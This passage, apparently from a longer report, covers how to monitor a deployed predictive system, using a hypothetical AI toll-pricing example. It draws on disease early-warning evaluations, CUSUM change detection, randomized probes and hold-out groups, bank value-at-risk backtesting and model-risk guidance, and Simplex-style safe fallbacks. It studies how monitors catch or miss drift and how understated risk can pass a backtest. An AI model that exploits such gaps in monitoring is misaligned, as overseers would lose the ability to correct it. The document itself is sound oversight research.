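The share of alerts that count as real depends on whether the standard is a verified alert or an outbreak. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* reports that a national system in Yemen sent 2,075 alerts in 2013. Staff verified 1,561 of them as true, a predictive value of 75%, but only six turned out to be outbreaks.

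Ontario tried to make the response to alerts more consistent. Rivera, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response*, randomly assigned 15 local health agencies to carry on as usual or to receive a standard detector and a protocol for investigating alerts. In the first year, agencies with the protocol recorded that 3% of their alerts warranted action, against 79% at the others. The true gap was probably smaller, because staff often left this entry blank or contradicted it in their notes. In the second year the recorded figures were 29% and 38%, and the study found no lasting improvement in how agencies used alerts. Small agencies, whose staff did surveillance only part-time, had the most difficulty responding. The toll city plans to restore its old prices automatically if officials can't explain an alarm, and Ontario's experience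 is a reason not to rely on a written protocol alone.

A single city can run a surveillance system at modest cost. New York put the annual cost of running its system at $150,000, including routine follow-up of alarms but excluding development, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Developing BioSense, the CDC's national system, cost more than $75 million. The demand on staff attention may be a bigger problem than the expense. Buehler and colleagues want evaluators to ask whether false alarms ever left a department too complacent or overworked to respond to a real outbreak.

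### COVID-19 and sewage

The COVID-19 pandemic gave statisticians a large and well-recorded change to work on. Liang and Veeravalli (2021), in *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection*, designed a test that needs only the mean and variance of the data before a change. The user chooses a level η that would count as a new wave. If μ₀ is the normal average and x_n is the latest observation, the running sum is

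W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + x_n − (μ₀ + η)/2).

This has the same form as CUSUM for two bell curves, but the data don't have to follow a bell curve. The sum tends to rise only when the average is more than halfway from μ₀ to η.

Liang and Veeravalli applied the test to daily new cases in three US counties, using about a month of data from May and June 2020 as the baseline. They set η at 3.3 times the normal level. In all three counties, the sum stayed near zero for months, then rose sharply past the threshold around late November. They give no delay in days, and one would be hard to calculate without an agreed start date for each wave. Detection also depends heavily on the choice of η. With η at 3.3 times normal, the halfway point between normal and η is 2.15 times normal, so a lasting doubling of cases would not make the sum climb.

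The toll city could set μ₀ at 3% and η at 5%, which puts the halfway point at 4%, the upper edge of the response envelope. The sum would then tend to rise only if drivers had left the envelope. But a threshold that gives one false alarm in 1,000 days when drivers respond by 3% would give a false alarm about every five months if they settled at 3.9%, where the proof still holds.

Sewage monitoring, which many places adopted during the pandemic, reduces the number of steps between infection and data. Infected people can shed the coronavirus in their stool whether or not they feel ill, so a sample from a treatment plant can contain virus from people who never see a doctor or take a test. In principle, this could reveal outbreaks like the 36 in New York in which hardly anyone went to an emergency department. The warning time depends on how often the plant takes samples and how fast the laboratory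 analyses them. A sample can't show who is infected, so officials still have to find that out by other means.

### What carries over to an AI system

Health departments have some advantages that the operator of an AI system may lack. They know to look for a rise in patients, while an operator whose model predicts how drivers respond to tolls has to look for either a stronger or a weaker response. Health departments also have daily counts going back years, know when flu usually comes, and can tune their detectors on past outbreaks. If the detector fails, a doctor may still find the first case within days, whereas drivers don't report that their response to tolls has changed.

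A verified model makes up for part of this. The response envelope serves as the toll city's case definition, and it has one advantage over what health departments use, because Buehler and colleagues say that confirming an outbreak is a matter of judgement. When the city tests its monitor on simulated drivers, it could also follow Jackson and colleagues by adding the invented changes to its real traffic records, so that the test includes real holidays and roadworks. The test would still cover only the kinds of change that someone had thought of.

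An AI operator may also have much better data. If the toll system logs every crossing immediately, there is no 14-day wait for traffic counts, and the city's timeliness improves from 64 days to 50. If records of individual journeys also halved the daily noise, CUSUM's delay would fall from 43 days to 15, and timeliness would improve to 22 days. Halving the noise may be optimistic, because the same weather affects all the journeys on a given day.

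Detailed records would also help with the investigation. When a hospital has 55 patients with flu-like illness instead of the usual 50, officials can't tell which five are extra, so they have to investigate all 55. The toll city could look up which regular drivers had changed their habits and ask them why. On this evidence, an operator with good logs could probably detect a large, sudden change faster than a health department can. I would not expect the same advantage for small or gradual changes unless the data were much less noisy, because health detectors did worst on those changes even with years of daily counts.

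## Deliberate experiments to test whether responses have changed

The delays calculated so far assume that the city gets a new measurement of drivers' response every day. In practice, it gets one only when the toll changes for a reason unrelated to traffic, which rarely happens in a good toll system.

Suppose the system forecasts 3% more trips than usual on a Friday and raises the toll by 10% to prevent them. Drivers cut their trips by 3%, so the count comes out normal. Anyone comparing that Friday with other days would find a higher toll and the same number of trips, as if drivers ignored tolls. If the same toll increase later cuts trips by only 1%, the system will keep raising the toll until the count is normal again. Officials might notice tolls rising, but that would also happen if more people wanted to cross. Traffic counts therefore become less informative about drivers as the system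 gets better at controlling traffic, and officials can't learn how drivers respond to toll changes if the toll never changes.

The city can avoid this problem by setting the toll partly at random. If a coin toss decides between a high and a low toll, the choice can't depend on the weather or football matches, so any lasting difference in trips between high-toll and low-toll days comes from the toll.

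### Paying now to learn sooner

Around 1960, the Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a controller's actions can both change the system and affect how much is learned about it. Dual control means choosing actions with both effects in mind.

Suppose the toll city has 100 quiet days ahead, followed by a 100-day bridge repair during which the system will depend on raising the toll. There is a 10% chance that drivers' response has dropped from 3% to 1%. If it has, using the system during the repair will cause 1,000 minutes of ambulance delay. Going back to the old price list during the repair will cause 200 minutes, whatever drivers do. Without more evidence, the city should use the system, because its expected delay is 100 minutes, compared with 200 for the price list.

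During the quiet period, however, the city could toss a coin each morning and set the toll 5% above or 5% below its usual level. After 50 days of each, the difference in trips measures the response to a 10% rise with a standard error of one percentage point. The city's best rule is then to withdraw the system if the measured response is below about 1.6%. Suppose this variation adds 20 minutes of ambulance delay in total, and that the added delay grows with the square of the variation because queues lengthen faster as a road fills up.

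| Daily variation in the toll | Delay during the quiet period, in minutes | Expected delay during the repair, in minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5% up or down | 5 | 87 | 92 |
| 5% up or down | 20 | 56 | 76 |
| 10% up or down | 80 | 25 | 105 |

A moderate amount of variation is best here. The largest variation gives the clearest answer but costs more than the answer is worth.

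The evidence per day also grows with the square of the variation, so using smaller probes doesn't reduce the total loss from collecting the same amount of evidence. It spreads that loss over more days and delays detection.

### Choosing the most informative action

For large γ, no detector's worst-case delay can be much shorter than log γ / D, and the lottery shows that the city's own actions affect D. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides, 2023) proves the corresponding bound for an operator who can choose among several actions, where D is the largest divergence that any of the actions gives.

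The best action depends on what has changed, which the city does not know. If commuters respond differently, it should vary the toll in the morning rush hour, but if leisure drivers do, it should vary the toll on Saturdays. Veeravalli and colleagues designed a procedure that estimates the most likely change from a window of recent observations, then picks the action that would give the most evidence for it. It occasionally picks an action at random instead, because a city that tested only on Saturdays could never tell a change among commuters from a change among lorry drivers. Acting at random on one day in ten would lengthen the delay in detecting a change by about 11%, so they make random actions rarer as false alarms become rarer, and that percentage falls to zero in the limit.

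Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who learns about a slot machine only by playing it. *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama, 2021) studies it for operators who don't have the resources to run all their sensors at once. *Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard bandit algorithm that favours options that have given good results or that it has seldom tried. In the paper's simulations, the adapted algorithm outperformed earlier methods and needed much less computation.

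*Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) adds a limit on how often the operator may use an expensive experiment before a change. The detector starts with the expensive experiment and switches to a cheap one when the evidence points away from a change. It switches back when the cheap experiment's results start to suggest a change, or after a set number of observations. Its worst-case delay is longer than that of CUSUM with the expensive experiment every day, but the difference stays bounded as false alarms become rarer.

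This works because the costs arise mostly before the change and the benefit comes after it, when the detector mostly uses the expensive experiment. In the toll city, 2.5% variation could be the cheap experiment and 10% the expensive one. The theory assumes that the operator knows which experiment is better and that either could detect the change, so a constant toll wouldn't qualify as the cheap experiment. The forced return to the expensive one would still give the city some data.

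### What economists found about experimenting on purpose

*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) showed that a decision-maker's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. This can happen even if the decision-maker weighs the value of information perfectly, because learning more may mean giving up more reward than the information would bring.

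Wieland's *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation* gives a simple example of how an agent can fail to learn which model is right. The agent chooses x and wants the outcome y to be zero. The agent knows that, apart from noise, either y = 4 − x or y = x − 1, so the right choice is 4 or 1 respectively. An agent who thinks both equations equally likely and considers only today's result chooses the midpoint, 2.5. But both equations predict y = 1.5 there, so the outcome is no evidence for either. The agent will choose 2.5 again tomorrow and keep missing the target by 1.5. An agent who also cares about future results chooses a value closer to 1 or 4 to find out which equation is right.

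Wieland then simulated agents who knew neither the slope nor the intercept of the line. After 20 periods, 11% of those who never experimented were still far from the right action, compared with 0.8% of those who experimented optimally and put a high value on the future. Experimenting reduced the average total loss by 31%. When changing x added to the loss, up to 44% of the agents who never experimented were still far off after 20 periods. An operator that dislikes changing its tolls is therefore especially likely to get stuck at the wrong ones.

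In one run, the passive agent held the same wrong belief for almost 40 periods and then corrected it within a few. Wieland points out that an outside observer would think the world had changed, when only the agent's beliefs had. The toll city could make this mistake about its own system and conclude that drivers changed in a particular week, when the system had only corrected its estimate of how they had always behaved.

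Other work found much smaller gains. Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, imagined a central bank in the early 1960s that had to choose between two models that fitted American data almost equally well. Planned inflation lowers unemployment in only one of them. They compared a bank that experimented deliberately to one that learned only from whatever happened. Experimenting shortened the median time to find the right model by about 10%, or two years, and the overall benefit was small.

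Learning was slowest when the bank's ordinary policy hardly varied. A bank that was almost sure, wrongly, that inflation couldn't lower unemployment kept inflation steady. It took a median of 67 years to discover its mistake without experiments and 62 with them. A bank with the opposite mistaken belief took 27 years without experiments and 24 with them, because it kept adjusting inflation and could observe the effect on unemployment.

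The two studies differ mainly in how much evidence arrives without deliberate experiments. The central bank had only two models to compare, which disagreed sharply, and random shocks to the economy helped it tell them apart. Cogley and colleagues warn that real policymakers have vaguer doubts, so the paper understates how hard learning is. Wieland's agents could settle on actions that taught them nothing. A city whose tolls hardly vary seems closer to Wieland's case.

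But uncertainty is also a reason for caution. In Wieland (1998), *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, the best policy balances caution against experiment. It is usually more cautious than a policy that ignores the uncertainty, except when uncertainty is very high and inflation is close to its target. By analogy, the toll city should experiment most when it has good reason to doubt its model and traffic is running well.

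### CheckerBoard detection

An experiment can also show whether the system itself is changing people, which affects the remedy. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for this, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. It replaces a model's predictions with a fixed pattern and checks whether the population follows it.

Suppose a bank suspects that approving certain loans attracts more applicants of the same kind. It divides applicants into two groups by income. For a block of 1,000 applications, it treats one group as creditworthy and the other as not, and it swaps the groups after each block. If approvals attract similar applicants, the group being approved should grow during each block. A recession might also change who applies, but its effect wouldn't reverse every 1,000 applications. The method compares the first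 and last 100 cases of each block and uses a statistical test to check whether the changes depend on which group was treated as creditworthy.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with 100,000 cases per run and 50 runs per setting. It reliably detected strong performative drift but missed weak drift when the blocks were short, because the population had too little time to react. Longer blocks helped, but detection became much worse if sudden outside changes came more than once per block.

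When there was no performative drift, the method falsely reported it in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. A rate of 20% is far higher than users would expect from a statistical test with a 1% significance level, although the paper calls the false reporting rate low.

Detection also weakened as fewer cases went into the test. When the other cases went to a model that made random predictions, detection didn't fall much until that model handled 75% of all cases. Detection dropped noticeably at only 25% if the model influenced the population. Such a model soon pushes the population into a stable state, which leaves little change to detect. The toll city should therefore start its experiments at launch, before drivers settle into new habits.

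The simulations compared CheckerBoard with two standard drift detectors. The first, which tracks the data, detected performative drift better than CheckerBoard when it ran alongside the influential model, but it couldn't distinguish this drift from other kinds. The second, which tracks prediction errors, failed every time because a self-fulfilling prediction can make a model more accurate.

Researchers have no real dataset with known performative drift, so Gower-Winter and colleagues added artificial drift to three real ones. CheckerBoard detected the drift very well in data about loans and drinking water, except when it was weakest. It failed completely on credit card data, where only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent. This is discouraging for safety monitoring, because the cases that matter most are often rare.

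### Hold-out groups and their size

A hold-out group consists of people whom the system leaves alone. The toll city could randomly choose some regular drivers, identified by the electronic tags in their cars, and keep charging them the old price. If a railway line closes, both these drivers and those who pay the system's tolls will probably change their behaviour. If only the drivers who pay the system's tolls change, the system is the likely cause.

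The hold-out group also removes much of the noise, because both groups drive in the same weather. Suppose 20,000 regular drivers each cross on half of all days, and the system's toll is 10% above the old price. The table shows how long CUSUM would take to detect a drop in their response from 3% to 1%, with one false alarm every 1,000 days, if each driver's daily choice were an independent coin toss.

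| Drivers in the hold-out group | Share of all drivers | Random variation in the measured cut, in percentage points | Average delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 7.1 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 3.2 | 23 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 2.4 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1.4 | 6 |

Without a hold-out group, the delay was 43 days. A group of 1,000 almost halved it, but a group of 200 was too small to help. The real delays would probably be longer, because drivers have habits, so a group may differ from the rest by chance for months. The city could reduce this problem by recording both groups' trips before the test begins.

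Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for a simpler test, which asks only whether a prediction affects the outcome at all. The operator assigns one of two predictions at random. If the outcome then occurs with probability α₀ after one and α₁ after the other, each group needs about

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

cases for a test at the 5% level. The formula works for tolls too. If a 10% rise lowers the chance that a driver crosses from 50% to 48.5%, N is about 8,500. If it lowers the chance only to 49.5%, N is about 77,000. Even these numbers are optimistic. They put the typical result right at the threshold for detection, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the city would need roughly twice as many cases.

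However many cases an operator includes in an experiment, some effects will be too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these situations regions of indistinguishability, and they found an example in data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop. For a time, the shop had chosen at random whether to show a recommended item on the left, in the centre or on the right. Across all the men's data, position had a tiny but statistically significant effect on clicks. The test detected this effect in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 recommendations, and in 9% of samples of 10,000.

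The formula also assumes that everyone responds in roughly the same way. If a toll rise makes commuters leave the bridge and tourists take their place, the average may not change. The city would need a separate test for each group that its proof distinguishes.

### Objections to probing

An experiment may leave people who never agreed to it worse off. Cogley and colleagues quote Lucas's view that grand social experiments "are best admired at a distance", and the economist Alan Blinder similarly objected to experimenting on a real economy just to improve estimates. One reply is that the toll system already experiments on drivers, only without a control group. But that doesn't justify every experiment, since randomly adding a few cents to a toll is very different from randomly deciding whether a patient gets treatment. CheckerBoard requires the operator to misclassify some cases on purpose,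 and Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that this will sometimes be unethical.

The operator can reduce the harm by randomising only close calls, where it has no strong reason to prefer either decision, but it will then learn little about people whose cases are clear. Gower-Winter and Krempl go further and conclude that it may be wrong to use a predictive model at all if the effects are too subtle to detect with modest resources, experiments are unethical and no other method works. That seems right for a system whose safety depends on how people respond.

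Consent is difficult because the people who volunteer for an experiment may differ from those who don't. Commuters with no other way to get to work might refuse the toll lottery, and they are the most likely to respond weakly. The city council could instead approve the lottery after a public debate, publish its limits and compensate drivers who lose a lot from it. This is weaker than individual consent, but cities already set tolls this way.

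A probe can also invalidate the proof it is meant to check. If half of all drivers are in the hold-out group and the others cut their trips by 3%, the total cut is only 1.5%, which is below the response envelope. With 5% of drivers in the group, the total cut is 2.85% and the proof still holds. The builders therefore have to include the experiment in the proof from the start. They should also rule out probes on days with no safety margin, even though those are the days when the city would most like to know how drivers respond.

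People may notice a probe and exploit it. Hold-out drivers could lend their cheap tags to neighbours, and a delivery firm that wants to exaggerate its response would only have to do so on test days. Frequent random changes are harder to exploit than a fixed schedule, but drivers can still see the price each day.

The groups also affect each other. When the toll keeps some drivers off the bridge, traffic moves faster and hold-out drivers may use it more. If tolled drivers cut their trips by 3% and hold-out drivers add 1%, the city will measure a response of about 4%. A tolled driver who finds a good back street may also tell a colleague in the hold-out group, which would make the measured response too small. The city could avoid much of this by randomising whole districts or weeks instead of individual drivers, but it would then have far fewer units to compare. If it randomised by week, the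 effects of weather would also no longer cancel out.

### Whether small, brief probes reveal the response to lasting policies

People may respond more strongly to temporary changes than to lasting ones, as in Lucas's tax credit example, so a toll lottery might mislead the city. Suppose drivers' lasting response to a 10% rise has fallen to 1%, but another 1% of trips move from high-toll days to low-toll days. The city will measure a 3% difference between high-toll and low-toll days and conclude that nothing has changed. Brief probes can also understate the response, because they miss slow adjustments such as changing jobs.

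Hold-out groups are better in this respect because a driver can stay in one for a year. The city could compare them with a third group whose tolls change daily. If the daily lottery and the year-long comparison give different results, the lottery can still provide a quick warning, but the city shouldn't use it to confirm that the response is inside the envelope.

Size is a harder problem than duration. Drivers may ignore a 5% change and react strongly to 40%, so a line fitted to the results of small probes may be badly wrong for large changes. Some responses also occur only when everyone faces the same policy. A bus company won't add a route for 1,000 drivers in an experiment, and employers won't change their working hours for them, but both might respond if the whole city paid the higher toll.

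The safest course is to forbid the system to use tolls much higher than those it has already tried across the city, and to raise that limit in steps, measuring again after each one. The city would lose some of the system's benefits, because the system might need an untested toll after a serious accident.

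## How bank supervisors test risk models in use

Every evening, a large bank estimates how much its traders could lose the next day, and a day later it can check the estimate against what happened. Its supervisors use these estimates to decide how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank must hold, so they have a reason to keep testing the model that produces them. Since the late 1990s, a model that fails too often has cost its bank money.

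If a bank's model estimates a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level, it predicts that the bank will lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. Formally, if F(x) is the probability that tomorrow's loss is at most x, the value at risk at level p is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least p. A day on which the loss exceeds the value at risk is called an exception.

### Counting exceptions

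The Basel Committee is an international group of bank supervisors whose members write its standards into their own countries' rules. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) describes the standard test. Each quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the past year (about 250 trading days). A correct model should have two or three.

A bank's capital requirement was at least three times its ten-day value at risk, and too many exceptions raised that multiplier. With up to four exceptions, the bank was in the green zone and the multiplier stayed at three. Five, six, seven, eight or nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone and raised the multiplier by 0.40, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85 respectively. Ten or more put it in the red zone and raised the multiplier to four. Supervisors could waive the yellow-zone increase if the bank showed that its model was sound. The red-zone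 increase was automatic, apart from one narrow exemption, and the bank had to start improving the model immediately.

The Committee chose three zones because no single threshold works well. A correct model falls outside the green zone in 10.8% of years, while a model that covers only 98% of days remains inside the zone in 43.9% of years. The first, third and fourth columns of the table come from the Committee's figures. The other two come from an illustrative calculation that assumes profits and losses follow a bell curve and supervisors never waive an increase.

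| Days the model really covers | Reported value at risk, as a share of the correct one | Chance of the green zone | Chance of the red zone | Average capital, in multiples of the correct value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 89% | 0.03% | 3.05 |
| 98% | 88% | 44% | 3% | 2.93 |
| 97% | 81% | 13% | 22% | 2.94 |
| 95% | 71% | 0.5% | 80% | 2.79 |

The last column shows that a bank can still hold less capital by understating its risk, despite the supervisors' penalties. The Committee set the increases in the multiplier to bring a faulty model roughly back to the 99% standard, so a bank that gets caught has to hold about as much capital as an honest one. But supervisors don't always catch it, and the multiplier never goes above four. A bank that understates its risk by 29% will usually be in the red zone and will still hold less capital than an honest one. The deterrent should be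 the supervisor's power to forbid the model altogether.

Counting exceptions also wastes data. In the bell-curve example, suppose the standard deviation of daily results rises by 13%, just enough to reduce a model's coverage from 99% to 98%. The exact profits and losses then provide about four times as much evidence per day as a record of which days were exceptions. The Committee knew its test was weak but preferred it because it is simple and assumes little, mainly that one day's result doesn't affect the next.

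Supervisors also have to decide what to compare the estimate with. Value at risk is calculated from the positions a bank holds at the end of the day, but the next day's results also include fees and the effects of new trades. Fee income can hide a model's errors, and trading during the day can make an accurate model appear to fail. The Committee therefore urged banks to run the test twice, once on actual results and once on the results they would have had without any new trades. The toll city has a similar problem when roadworks change its traffic counts, and it could also keep both the raw counts and a series corrected for the roadworks.

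### Exceptions that come together

A bank with four exceptions in a year is in the green zone whether they are scattered or fall on successive days. Scattered exceptions are probably bad luck, but four in a row suggest that the bank's model adjusts too slowly when markets become turbulent. They are also more dangerous, because the bank has to survive all four losses before it can raise new capital.

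Two standard tests go beyond the Basel zones. Paul Kupiec's test, from 1995, compares how well the observed exception rate and the promised rate explain the data. With x exceptions in n days and a promised rate of q, the statistic is

LR = 2 log[ (x/n)^x (1 − x/n)^(n−x) / (q^x (1 − q)^(n−x)) ],

and the test rejects the model at the 5% level if LR is above 3.84. For 250 days and q = 1%, it rejects models with seven or more exceptions, and also models with none, which are probably too cautious. The 5% is only approximate for so few exceptions. A correct model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and at least seven in 1.4%, so the test rejects it 9.5% of the time.

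In 1998, Peter Christoffersen added a test of whether an exception is more likely the day after another exception. For four exceptions in a row, its statistic is about 23, above the threshold of 3.84. If the four exceptions fall on alternate days, the statistic is about 0.1, because the test compares only consecutive days. A supervisor who relied on it would miss a fortnight in which every second day was an exception.

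### Exceptions in a crisis

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, losses at several large banks exceeded their value at risk far more often than one day in 100. A sudden rise in volatility can easily have this effect. If the standard deviation of a bank's daily results doubles and the bank doesn't update its model, the chance of an exception rises from 1% to 12% a day. A bank that starts with no exceptions will then have five after an average of about 41 trading days and ten after about 82. The supervisor may then have to wait up to three months for the next quarterly count.

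If the bank updates its model, its value at risk doubles. If the multiplier also rises from three to four, the bank will need 2.7 times as much capital as before, just when it is losing money. It can avoid needing the extra capital by selling assets or refusing to trade, which may make markets worse for everyone else.

Supervisors faced this problem at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, announced a temporary cut in capital requirements for trading risks (ECB, 2020). It cited extraordinary market volatility and said it wanted banks to keep markets working. It planned to review the decision after six months.

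The ECB kept counting exceptions. The multiplier for the banks it supervises had a quantitative part, which rises with exceptions, and a qualitative part, which supervisors set to compensate for other ways a bank might underestimate its risk. According to the law firm Ganado's *ECB banking supervision provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market risk*, the ECB lowered the qualitative part to offset the rise in the quantitative part.

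There is a good case for this relief. The 1996 framework allows for a "major regime shift" that produces many exceptions for a single reason. Ten exceptions in one month of panic are much weaker evidence of a badly built model than ten unrelated ones, and the framework suggests that supervisors might just tell the bank to update its model quickly. But the Basel Committee wanted this exemption to be extremely rare. The extra capital is meant to cover losses that the model underestimates, and it is still needed when the model fails because the world changed. The ECB also reduced a charge for other weaknesses, which the pandemic had not fixed.

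On balance, the relief seems a sound response to a badly designed penalty, which was most expensive when it was most likely to apply. The exception count stayed visible and the ECB set a date for reviewing the relief, so the count still worked as a warning. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (Kou and Peng, 2014) mentions an alternative from earlier work, a multiplier that rises in booms and falls in recessions. Banks would then build up capital before they needed it.

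The case for an exemption is weaker for the toll city. If a rail strike pushes drivers' response outside the envelope, the proof doesn't apply during the strike, even if the builders aren't to blame. Officials might still decide that keeping the system on would do less harm than turning it off, but they should record that they are running it without a valid proof.

### Testing the size of rare losses

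Suppose two banks both report a value at risk of $10 million and both exceed it on one day in 100. Both pass the Basel test, even though one loses $11 million on those days and the other loses $50 million. Partly for this reason, newer Basel rules rely mainly on expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, which is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days.

Expected shortfall is harder to test. Value at risk has a scoring rule that gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true value. Kou and Peng explain that no such rule exists for expected shortfall alone, so a supervisor can't rank two banks' forecasts of it by their average error. Kou and Peng prefer the median loss on the worst days. At the 97.5% level, this equals the value at risk at the 98.75% level, so a supervisor can test it by counting exceptions.

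Ruodu Wang, Qiuqi Wang and Johanna Ziegel developed another solution, which they call e-backtesting. It bets against the bank's forecasts day by day, like the betting tests for drivers. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, give the formula. If the bank reports value at risk z and expected shortfall r at level p, and then loses x, the day's score is

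e = max(0, x − z) / ((1 − p)(r − z)).

The ratio e is the loss beyond the value at risk divided by the average that the bank's own forecasts imply for that loss. If the value at risk is right and the expected shortfall isn't too low, e averages at most 1. Under those conditions, a bettor who stakes a share λ of their wealth each day can't expect to gain, because each bet multiplies their wealth by 1 − λ + λe.

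Suppose p is 97.5%, z is $10 million, r is $12 million and λ is 1%. On an ordinary day e is zero, so the bettor loses 1%. If the bank loses $14 million, e is 80 and the bettor's wealth grows by 79%. If the supervisor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 10, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%, so the supervisor doesn't need to wait for the end of a quarter.

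The test's speed depends on which forecast is wrong. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, study how much data it needs when the value at risk is correct but the bank understates how far losses go beyond it. In an illustrative calculation, the bettor in the example takes roughly 950 trading days, or nearly four years, to reach 10 if losses beyond the value at risk follow an exponential distribution and are on average twice as large as the bank's forecasts imply. Counting exceptions would not reveal this error, because they occur as often as they should.

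The test is much faster if both forecasts are too low. If the standard deviation of a bell curve doubles and the bank updates neither forecast, the same bettor reaches 10 in about 27 trading days. The bank would take about 41 trading days to enter the yellow zone, which a bank with a correct model also enters in about 11% of years.

This test assumes that the bank reports its true value at risk. A supervisor who doesn't have that figure can't safely replace it with an estimate. Wang and Yu show that any error in the estimate makes the bet favourable even when the expected shortfall is right, so they instead calculate the bettor's wealth for every plausible value at risk and use the lowest result. This limits false alarms but makes real problems harder to detect. The version for real markets doesn't need the bank's value at risk, but it does need its own model of how each day's typical loss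 and volatility depend on recent days.

### Who checks the model

A bank may use hundreds of models for lending, trading and other decisions. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), described how to keep these models under control in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). Before a bank uses a model, people who didn't build it and have no stake in its approval should check its theory and data. While the model is in use, the bank should monitor whether changes in markets, products or customers have made it unsuitable. It should also compare the model's forecasts with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis.

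The guidance warns that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, so the bank needs critics from outside the business with enough influence to get a model changed. Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. Staff who override a model should record why, because frequent overrides suggest that something is wrong with it. When a bank adjusts a model, it should test the old and new versions side by side.

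A similar UK document, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, published in 2023), took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A named senior manager must take responsibility for the whole process. The Authority expects banks to set thresholds for acceptable performance in advance and to consider restricting or prohibiting some uses of a model that breaches them. Banks should also record the range of data on which they fitted each model, called its operating boundaries, and treat its results as riskier outside that range. For the toll system, those boundaries would be the range of tolls it has already tried.

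The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. It keeps independent challenge, monitoring and outcomes analysis, but lets the frequency of reviews vary, where SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year. Supervisors won't criticise banks merely for not following the new guidance, although they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". KPMG (2026) reported that the regulators planned to ask for information about such models. For now, American banks have detailed guidance on monitoring an ordinary credit model but much less on monitoring an AI agent that talks to borrowers, whose responses may be harder to predict.

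The Basel Committee lists its 1996 framework as superseded, but supervisors still count exceptions. Under the newer Basel rules, banks also run backtests for individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year must calculate its capital with a standard formula instead of the bank's own model. This is close to an automatic fallback, and it applies only to the desk where the model failed.

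### What the toll city could borrow

Counting exceptions would be a poor test for the city. Suppose the city's forecast gives a lower limit for each day's cut in trips, and the measured cut should fall below that limit, causing an exception, on one day in 100. If drivers' response drops from 3% to 1%, the chance of an exception rises to only 2.7% a day. After a full year, the city would still have about a one-in-five chance of being in the green zone. CUSUM would detect the drop in 43 days on average.

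The rules around the count are more useful. A bank records its value at risk before the day's trading begins, so nobody can improve the forecast afterwards. The toll system could likewise record its forecast every morning and send a copy to an outside auditor. Such a record would have helped the outsiders who found inconsistencies in Google's old flu estimates.

Banks also know in advance what penalty a given number of exceptions carries, and in the yellow zone they have to argue for leniency. The city could likewise write the consequences of its two alarm levels into the system's licence, and require the operator to show after a first alarm that drivers still respond as the proof assumes. An outside body should judge that evidence, because a city that earns money from tolls has a financial reason to believe the system works.

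The penalty also has to be large enough. If the city fined the operator only as much as it saved by skipping a new survey of drivers, and caught it half the time, the operator would still save money on average by skipping the survey.

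## How the Simplex pattern switches to a safe fallback

Detecting a change protects people only if the operator has something safe to switch to. Engineers who build aircraft and robots have worked on safe fallbacks since 1994, when Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture as a way to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. Simplex combines an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe, with a baseline controller that performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the plant (the machine or process under control) and switches control to the baseline controller before the advanced one can cause an accident. The backups that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for AI systems have the same role as the baseline controller.

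Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the Simplex pattern suits machine learning because the safety proof doesn't get harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to redo it after every update. The advanced controller can even be a neural network or a human pilot.

### The recoverable set and the time to switch

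A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, but checking admissibility isn't enough to decide when to switch. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore define a smaller set of recoverable states. If the system starts in this set, the baseline controller will keep it there indefinitely.

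If the system starts in the recoverable set, it never breaks a constraint. At each check, the decision module can leave the advanced controller in charge only if nothing that controller does could take the system out of the set before the next check. Otherwise the module switches to the baseline controller, which keeps the system in the set. The system therefore always stays in the recoverable set, where every state is admissible.

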